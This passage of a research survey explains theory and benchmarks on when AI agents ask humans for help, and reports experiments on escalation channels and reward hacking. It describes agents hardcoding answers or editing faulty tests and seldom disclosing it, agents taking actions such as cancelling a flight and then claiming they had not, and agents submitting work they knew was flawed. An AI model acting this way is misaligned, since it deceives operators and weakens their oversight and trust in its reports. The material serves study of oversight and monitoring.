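The paper's first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor a question approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The agent can rule out this outcome only if it keeps asking at a steady rate.

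For the proof, Plaut and colleagues construct a hard problem. Inputs fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, which they divide into equal sections. There are two actions, and a coin toss for each section determines which one is perfectly safe there. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section, but its risk falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

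The number of sections is the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps. That is far more sections than questions, so in most sections the agent never asks and can only guess. It is also far fewer sections than steps, so the agent guesses many times in each of these.

For example, suppose *L* = 1 and the agent can ask 10,000 questions during a job of 100 million steps. The job is then divided into a million sections, and the agent asks in at most 1% of them. Each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 4 million on average. But the agent takes the wrong action about 50 million times, so its chance of surviving is roughly 4 in a million. The number of sections matters because, with one section per step, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive at least 61% of the time.

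Since the agent does this badly on average over the coin tosses, it must do at least this badly on some particular set of tosses. Knowing all the inputs in advance would not help, because the agent still wouldn't know what the mentor would do.

This is a worst-case result, and few real mentors follow a rule with no pattern at all. It shows that even when cases are similar, the mentor's behaviour must also be simple enough to learn before an AI system can safely ask for help only rarely.

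### When questions can become rare

The positive theorem adds the condition that the agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's and that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues give two versions. In one, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. In the other, it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning they cannot concentrate too heavily on a tiny set of cases.

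The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, a doctor might refuse any dose above some fixed limit. Rules of this kind have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any single dose safe or unsafe, but cannot label a low dose unsafe and a higher one safe. In the coin-toss problem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as the job gets longer.

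Under either version, together with local generalization, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, restate it in a more general form. For a choice between two actions, it runs as follows:

1. The agent lists a finite number of rules that the mentor might be following and gives them equal weight. Its record of the mentor's answers is empty.
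2. When a case arrives, the agent proposes an action at random in proportion to the weights. If rules with 80% of the weight favour an action, the agent proposes it with 80% probability.
3. It searches its record for the most similar case in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that case is further away than a set cut-off, or if there is no such case, the agent asks. It copies the mentor's action and adds the case to its record.
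5. Otherwise, it takes the action it proposed.
6. On a small random share of steps, whether or not the case is familiar, it also asks in order to update the weights. Rules that disagree with the mentor lose weight.

The third step checks whether the mentor took the proposed action in a similar case, not just whether the agent has seen a similar case. Suppose the agent proposes to leave a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray alone. A record of the mentor leaving a 3 mm spot alone counts in favour of going ahead. A record of the mentor ordering a biopsy for a 3 mm spot does not, however similar the images are. Without the random questions in the last step, the agent would never find out about its errors in cases it considers familiar.

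The proof multiplies the number of times the agent's action differs from the mentor's by the harm each difference can do. The learning procedure limits the number, and the cut-off limits the harm to *L* times the cut-off distance. On longer jobs the agent uses a smaller cut-off, and the harm from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

The agent asks for help more often when it takes more measurements to describe a case. With one measurement, and ignoring constant factors, the number of questions grows as *T* to the power 3/4, where *T* is the number of steps. The agent would then ask on 10% of steps in a job of 10,000 steps and 1% in a job of 100 million. With ten measurements the power is 21/22, and the agent would still ask on about 43% of 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many measurements.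 They suggest that starting the agent with a set of existing data could improve the bounds a lot.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. But in many real tasks, an action determines what the agent will face later. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try.

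Under some earlier definitions of regret, an agent that chose Hell would still do well, because its actions are judged only against the best it could do from wherever it ends up. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so the agent's choices there count as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same place, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, almost all the reward it could have earned.

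They prove that the same algorithm works in this setting, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. Its average loss of reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The key step is showing that regret in the new setting is at most *T* + 1 times regret in the catastrophe model, if that regret is measured by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them. In a job of 10,000 steps with at most 1 unit of reward per step, a catastrophe regret of 0.01 limits the total loss to about 100 units. The bound is therefore useful only if the total regret in the catastrophe model approaches zero, not just the average per step.

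Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because listing the candidate rules takes too much computation.

### What the theorem implies for removing the mentor

In the one-measurement example, an agent on a job of 100 million steps handles 99% of them alone. It still needs a mentor, because it asks about a million questions, and many of these concern the cases least like anything in its record. Without the mentor, the agent has no answer to copy in the fourth step of the algorithm. If it takes its proposed action anyway, nothing limits how much harm a mistake can do. The guarantee depends on the mentor being there whenever the agent asks, even when questions become rare.

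There is some case for eventually removing help. If all possible cases lie within fixed limits and the cut-off for familiarity stays the same, the agent will eventually have few unfamiliar cases left to ask about. But a longer job calls for a smaller cut-off, which makes some familiar cases unfamiliar again. The operator would also have to be confident that no new kind of case will turn up, which seems hard to justify for a car on public roads.

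As with deferral, the mentor could be a stronger model instead of a person, with the same loss of recourse.

### Mentors who err, answer late or are absent

The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of acting safely on each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and so does an agent with no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." This is reasonable, but the operator still has to find out how safe the mentor is. The model also assumes that the mentor always follows the same rule, whereas real experts get tired.

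An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor. The 2025 paper cites a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent approaches the best possible reward, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result therefore helps with a mediocre mentor but not a dangerous one. It also requires a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

In the model, the mentor's answer always arrives before the agent has to act. This assumption is stronger than it looks. A driverless car waiting its turn for a remote helper falls outside the model because the car is still acting while it waits, for example by blocking a junction.

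In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. They point out that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical, and that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help arrives. Their agent can either follow an existing policy, which works well in familiar conditions, or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

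They prove that if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that acts on its first case without checking how unfamiliar the case is can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero if every input is very unfamiliar, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining, and acting may be disastrous.

Caution works between these extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar conditions, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of steps (about 6.9 for 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a million). It divides the region into small cubes and acts within each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful. It always abstains outside the region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, average regret approaches zero.

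This is an alternative to a mentor, but it works only under much stricter conditions. Stopping must always be safe, as it might be for a trading program but not for a car on a motorway. The agent also learns from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, so someone has to be able to bear the harm they cause. Liaw and Plaut note that any given error in their model becomes tolerable if the job is long enough, so the model does not capture errors that are irreparable however long the agent continues. People whose cases fall outside the trusted region also never get a decision.

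### Misjudging what is familiar

Both algorithms depend on measuring how similar two cases are. In the X-ray example, if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would wrongly look familiar to an agent that had seen only spots just under 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the cases would place spots on either side of 3 mm far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description. But the distance measure must then reflect such jumps in risk. They concede that the algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

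Experiments suggest that imperfect detectors help but could be much better. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, tested whether letting agents request help when uncertain would stop them from pursuing the wrong goal in new surroundings. It concluded that this mostly would, although the methods had substantial weaknesses.

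Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their agents mastered a set of training tasks without access to an expert. They then faced unfamiliar tasks in which they could hand control to a simulated expert, for a penalty, and take it back. The researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over or take back control, across 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method was consistently the best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained directly on the test tasks. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of the decision rules that the methods could learn, so better rules may close some of it.

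Even a good detector would replace only part of what a mentor does. In simulated control tasks, *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) found that a signal could separate changed conditions from normal ones without improving actions. For one type of change, a component trained to recognise the better action reached 78% accuracy, yet control of the simulated walker did not improve. An agent that detects an unfamiliar case still needs a source for the right action, which in the asking algorithm is the mentor.

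## Tests of whether models know when to ask

The rules for deferring and the algorithms for asking both require a system that can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Researchers have started to measure how well language models do this. Some let a model choose between acting and escalating, and others withhold a fact that a task requires and record whether the model asks for it.

### Eight models and their implicit thresholds

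In *Act or Escalate?*, Matthew DiSorbo and Harang Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families, on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether hotel guests kept or cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A prediction counts as right if it matches the recorded decision, so a model that disagreed with a bad lending decision would be marked wrong.

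Each trial has two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then makes a prediction and gives a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it sees its prediction and either implements it or escalates the case to a human. The hint makes it possible to separate the model's chance of being right from the minimum chance at which it will act, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary use.

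DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation the model's implicit threshold. For example, if a model's line falls from 70% escalation at 60% accuracy to 30% at 90% accuracy, its threshold is 75%. The line is a simplification, because some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

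Running Chow's rule backwards shows how bad each threshold implies an error is, relative to a human review. A model that acts at 53% confidence behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and one that waits for 91% behaves as if it were about eleven times as bad.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
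| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in these runs did not mention costs. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points without changing the instructions. The two Qwen models are 25 points apart. Caution also doesn't track size consistently, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model is less cautious.

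DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and comparing how often it escalated with and without one. For example, if a model escalated 40% of cases without a hint, and also 40% when the hint stated an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its self-estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's self-estimate and not its threshold for escalating, which may not be true.

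Average accuracy estimates can hide large errors on particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% and was right 78% of the time, but it underestimated itself by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated itself by 27 points in one group of Wikipedia comments. An operator who used it for both jobs would get needless handoffs on the loans and miss necessary ones on the comments. Overconfidence also doesn't necessarily keep a model from escalating. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated most of its cases.

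These models are no longer current, and calibration seems to have improved since. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, as it stood in November 2026, found noticeably better calibration in recent frontier models. It found no such clear trend in discrimination, the ability to tell the tasks an agent will solve from those it won't. Handoff needs both calibration and discrimination. For example, an agent that is right on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but if it hands off tasks that fall below a confidence threshold, it will hand off none at a threshold of 75% and all of them at 85%.

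DiSorbo and Ju also tried telling the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They then counted how often each model made the right choice given the accuracy in the hint. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time without this statement and 63.9% with it. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 61.9% on its own, because its predictions improved but it escalated less. Combining the two gave 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the statement alone raised the figure from 64.7% to 75.8%, longer reasoning alone raised it to 73.2%, and both together raised it to 87.1%. The runs with longer reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise. Fine-tuning, which means further training on worked examples, did better still.

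So an operator can shift a model's threshold by stating a price, but has to check that the model responds to it. In the best prompted result, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, even though the prompt gave the relevant accuracy, a figure a deployed agent rarely has.

A fifth set of cases concerned whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested on these escalated between 68% and 98% of them, and the hint made little difference. DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions that have no agreed answer. It could equally be a trained reluctance to take positions on moral questions, in which case the models escalated because of the topic rather than their chance of being right.

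### Hidden gaps in programming and database work

The second turn in DiSorbo and Ju's protocol puts the choice to the model directly, but an agent in the middle of a long job has to notice for itself that there is something to ask about. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test of this at the data company Scale AI, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 300 tasks that leading models could already do, half programming and half writing database queries in SQL, and hid 1,131 "blockers" in them, usually three to five per task.

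A blocker is a gap that the agent cannot fill by searching or guessing. In 42% of cases a fact is missing, such as the definition of "quick" for a query that must count "quick pit stops" in motor races. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, a region whose boundaries people draw differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, for example a request for statistics on northern California schools that then names southern ones.

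Most blockers become apparent only once work has begun. Given the written database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers. With access, it found 61%. A check for ambiguity at the start of a job would therefore miss most of them.

When the agent calls ask_human, the language model that plays the human compares the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". A broad request for more detail counts as irrelevant. Each agent works under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool, and with all the missing information supplied at the start. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

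Trinh and colleagues score the questions separately from the work. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Their main measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent faces five blockers and asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different blocker, its recall is 4/5 (80%) and its precision is 4/50 (8%). Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent cannot get a good score by asking about everything.

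Low recall roughly means missed handoffs, and low precision needless ones. Ask-F1 weighs the two the same way for every task, but operators often should not. If a wrong guess could delete a customer's data, an operator might reasonably accept fifty questions to find four out of five blockers.

The first models that Trinh and colleagues tested, in the spring of 2026, did badly:

| Task type and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
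|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
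| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Recall is a better guide than the pass rate to how often an agent notices a gap. Pass rates make the agents look worse at asking because one missed blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 60% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently, it has a 13% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The 34% figure is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on SQL.

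The model families failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions (GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per SQL task) and acted on false beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 had documentation stating that a database column did not exist, but built its query on that column anyway. Gemini asked the most on SQL, 6.6 questions per task, but many were too broad. Claude explored at length and often recognised that it was stuck. The researchers classed 20 of its SQL runs without a tool for asking questions as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In 9 of these, Claude noted in its reasoning that something was badly wrong but submitted its work anyway. It did the same in 8 of 20 runs when it could ask. These counts are small, and a language model did the classifying, but they suggest that detecting a problem and acting on it are separate skills.

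The near-zero score without the tool is built into the test, because Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without the tool, and they rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess. The score doesn't mean that agents fail 95% of ordinary jobs when there is nobody to ask. Many vague instructions in everyday work have a sensible default, and an agent that asked about all of them would be a nuisance. Every task also contains blockers, so the test has no cases where the instructions are complete and the agent should ask nothing.

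### Pairs of tasks, one of which the agent should not do

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem with 263 pairs of tasks, set in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out the first but refuse or ask for clarification on the second. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from a policy document after confirming that the approved version dates from 2024. In the second task, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

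An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the researchers check the log to see whether the agent took the critical action and use a language model to judge whether its final message amounts to a refusal. The two checks have to agree.

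The test covered 17 models available in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, a statistical tie. The average was 45.7%, and the lowest score was GPT-4o's 33.0%. Across all the models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not.

The two leading models had the same paired score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 did 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. It was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting. An operator might reasonably prefer Gemini for drafting documents and Claude for moving money, but would need to see both rates to make that choice.

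Agents were best at recognising that they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs on average) and worst at noticing that two sources contradicted each other (28%). They correctly held back 58.5% of the time on tasks with actions that would change something, compared with 61.8% on tasks that only required a report. The theory of irreversible mistakes implies that they should hold back more often on the first kind of task.

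Liu and colleagues also classified how agents handled tasks they should not have completed. The agents stopped and said so in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8%, they took no critical action but never said that anything was wrong, which does no immediate harm but leaves the user unaware that the job needs attention. The remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, are the most troubling because the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

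In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared partway through a task, the agent had already seen it. A monitor that only checked whether the relevant information had reached the agent would have passed those runs as safe. This fits Claude's behaviour in the Scale AI test, where it noted that it was stuck and submitted anyway.

AgentAbstain counts both refusals and requests for clarification as abstention, so its scores do not show how often an agent would have brought a case to a person. The run also ends when the agent asks, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could have used an answer.

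### Newer models and other working conditions

How often an agent asks questions depends on both the model and the software around it. In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran the Scale AI tasks in commercial coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Several of these tools have a built-in way for the agent to question the user, but the agents rarely used it, sometimes because the surrounding software discouraged questions once coding had started.

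The researchers then added a custom question tool and firmer instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask. Codex, running GPT-5.5, asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and its pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%. For Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, pass@3 rose only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better when the researchers removed its permission to skip a question whenever it thought the existing code implied the answer. Changing the tool or the prompt is therefore likely to change how often an agent asks, and operators cannot rely on a score measured in another setup.

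Scores have risen a great deal since then. As of 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the public leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra has 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.00. The leaderboard gives no unit, but the scores appear to be pass@3 over both types of task, because GPT-5.3 Codex has 4.33 on the leaderboard and had 4% for pass@3 and 28% for Ask-F1 in the original paper.

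Some of the increase may come from changes in the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper but has 38.33 on the leaderboard. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, and developers may have trained models on similar ones. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should use the tool when it cannot resolve something. Many real jobs lack such a reminder. Still, a rise from about 24% to nearly 80% within a year is too large to dismiss. The best models of late 2026 can evidently find most hidden gaps in this kind of work when they are told that a human is available to answer. The leaderboard doesn't give Ask-F1 for the newer models, so it is harder to tell whether they choose their questions well or simply ask more of them.

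*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) reports a less flattering result. It tests models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or blending ingredients, in which an operator knows facts that the records omit, such as when a van has to be back. The tasks are mathematical problems, so a solver can calculate whether each fact changes the best plan. The researchers paired many of the facts that matter with "twins" that sound just as important but make no difference. For example, if one van's 10:00 deadline changes the plan, its twin could be a deadline for a second van that would have been back in time anyway.

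The four models tested were GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. With every fact supplied, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. When the models had to ask for facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of their irrelevant twins, which shows only a slight preference for useful questions. That preference disappeared on the larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

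All four of these models score between 41 and 62 on the Scale AI leaderboard. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56.33 there, yet in the planning test it averaged 0.6 questions per task and learned almost nothing. The tests differ in scoring as well as subject, since the leaderboard test allows three attempts and the planning test scores the first plan. Even so, good judgement about when to ask in code and database tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement in scheduling. Tang and colleagues also made their test artificially hard by forbidding the operator to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher would probably welcome.

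### What a simulated person leaves out

Most of these results come from conversations in which a language model or a stored answer stands in for the human. Tang and colleagues checked how much this matters by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to an incorrect plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7% of replies.

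When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked with people, 32.9% of its first plans were impossible, compared with 48.5% when it worked with the simulated operator. After revisions, the figures fell to 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. People were more useful before the first plan, and the simulated operator was slightly more useful afterwards, when it tended to supply the missing fact as it rejected a plan. The researchers therefore built a second simulator that imitates the human replies, and used it to compare the four models.

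Customer-service tests have a similar problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative: they gave all their details at the start and showed little frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people objected. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real people. The simulated users also rated the service higher than people did, so they would be a poor test of whether a customer wanted to talk to somebody else.

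In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so subtracting the same few points from every score would not correct the error. Changing the model simulating the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so tests that rely on them are least informative about how those customers would fare.

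A more realistic simulator would fix some of this, but it would still always be available to the agent. The ask_human tool answers at once, at any hour, and its fiftieth answer is as careful as its first. Every blocker has one correct resolution, which somebody wrote in advance. In a company, a question about two conflicting requirements might go to a manager who is on holiday, or start an argument between the two departments that wrote them. Whoever receives the question might also reply "use your judgement", which gives the agent no new information but seems to permit it to guess.

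The simulated human in the Scale AI and planning tests can also only supply facts or reject a plan. The agent asks how quick a "quick pit stop" is, receives a number and carries on. That kind of answer would not settle a disputed refund. DiSorbo and Ju's test lets the model pass on the whole decision, but the trial ends when the model escalates, and nobody receives the case.

An agent could do very well on all these tests and still behave badly on a night shift with no staff. None of them includes a run where the agent asks a good question and gets no reply, so they don't measure whether it would wait, stop or act on its original guess.

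## Experiments that give or withhold a way to report problems

The most direct way to learn what happens when an operator removes an escalation path is to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without one, keeping everything else fixed. Comparing a company's results before and after it cuts its human reviewers rarely isolates the effect of the cut, because the company may change the model, the instructions or the mix of cases at the same time. The agents in an experiment start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so adding an escalation path to some runs is equivalent to removing it from the others.

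In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) varied whether coding agents had a way to report defects as they worked on nine competition problems with faulty automated tests. One problem asks for pairs of whole numbers with a certain property and allows any valid pair, but its test accepts only one stored set of answers, which includes 20250126, the date of the contest. No method of solving the problem leads to that number, so a correct program fails.

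An agent in this position can submit the correct program and let it fail the faulty test, or it can cheat. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task it was meant to measure. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers into its program instead of computing them, or edited the test files. These tasks were possible without help, and the agent needed a person only so that it could report the faulty test. HiL-Bench's no-tool condition differs because it withholds facts that the agent needs to do the task.

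### What the tool and the policy changed

Gomez tested agents with a reporting tool, a written policy, both, or neither. The tool let agents send a report to "the human oversight team", with fields for the type of problem, the agent's assessment, what it had tried and what a reviewer should do. The policy prohibited specific kinds of cheating and appeared in the agent's workspace, along with an instruction to follow it. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times under each of the four conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

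| Condition | Runs with reward hacking | Share of 360 runs | Problems solved | Reports sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% | 50.6% | no tool |
| Reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% | 53.6% | 59 |
| Written policy | 35 | 9.7% | 53.1% | no tool |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% | 52.5% | 95 |

The tool and the policy document together cut reward hacking by more than three-quarters and eliminated it in six of the eight models. All 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. A short instruction not to cheat, on its own, did worse than the policy alone or the combination, at 16.9%.

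Agents solved about as many problems in every condition. Because the tests were unreliable, Gomez used separately written checkers to decide which programs were correct. The share of problems solved was 1.9 percentage points higher with both than with neither, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. Agents also did not seem to use reports as a way of giving up. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent 24 reports in its 45 runs with both, and in ten of those runs it also submitted a correct program.

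The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did. For an operator who already has such a policy and removes only the tool, the relevant comparison is between the 5.3% cheating rate with both and the 9.7% rate with the policy alone, a difference of 16 runs. Six of those 16 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which sent no reports when it had both, so its improvement must have come from chance or from the instructions. Agents with only the policy were told not to complete a task that conflicted with it, while agents with both were told to escalate and that escalating would not count as failing.

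The tool's instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the drop from 23.6% to 15.0% combines the effects of having a channel and being told to prefer it. A neutral description of the tool would have separated the two effects. Gomez acknowledges both problems.

### What reached the operator

The operator also learned things from the reports that it would otherwise have missed. To measure this, Gomez compared the reports with monitoring, in which a language model read each agent's visible reasoning and code comments and looked for complaints about the tests. The monitor was not told what the faults were. A further check then compared each complaint and report with a list of the known faults.

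In the 720 runs where agents had the tool, monitoring alone identified the actual fault in 275 (38.2%), and adding the reports raised this to 348 (48.3%). Monitoring also found about 38% of the faults when agents had no tool, so it did not make up for the missing reports. Reports were also more reliable, with 153 of 154 (99.4%) naming the actual fault, compared with 684 of the 797 complaints that monitoring picked up (85.8%).

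A report can add useful information even when monitoring has caught the fault. In one run on the contest-date problem, Claude Fable 5 gave the correct diagnosis in both its reasoning and its report. In the report, it also explained that it had checked its method on every input up to 2,000, confirmed that the stored answers and its own were both valid, and worked out a replacement test that would run in milliseconds. An engineer could act on the report at once, but with only the reasoning would have to find the diagnosis and then work out the repair.

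Agents could always have used their submitted answer to mention a fault, but they seldom did. Reading the submitted answers as well as the reasoning raised detection by only 2.4 points without the tool but by 9.9 points with it, partly because the tool's automatic reply invited agents to leave a comment about the problem. So if the tool is removed, the operator loses some of these comments as well as the reports.

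The agents rarely disclosed the cheating, either. Across the four conditions, they edited the test files in 95 runs and mentioned the edit in the submitted answer in only three. In 70 of the 95, the program was correct, so the agent had arguably just repaired a broken test. If those runs don't count as reward hacking, the totals for the four conditions fall to 55, 38, 17 and 13, and the tool adds little to the policy's effect. But the operator would still have a changed test and, in nearly every case, no notice of the change.

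For some models, removing the reporting tool would barely change the usual measures of performance. Claude Fable 5 never cheated and solved 30 of 45 problems, whether it had the policy alone or both the policy and the tool. It sent eight reports when it had the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol also never cheated, and it solved 23 problems with the policy alone and 24 with both, but it sent 21 reports when it had the tool. An operator who looked only at cheating and solved problems would conclude that the tool had no effect on these models and could safely be removed. Without the reports, the faulty tests would stay in place and reject correct programs from the next agent or a human programmer.

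How much an operator loses without a reporting channel depends on what else it can see. Monitoring found the fault in 78% of Fable's runs across the whole experiment but in only 10% of Sol's. Sol named the fault in a report in 31% of the runs where it had the reporting tool. The channel therefore seems most valuable for models whose visible reasoning reveals little, which are also the hardest to supervise by other means.

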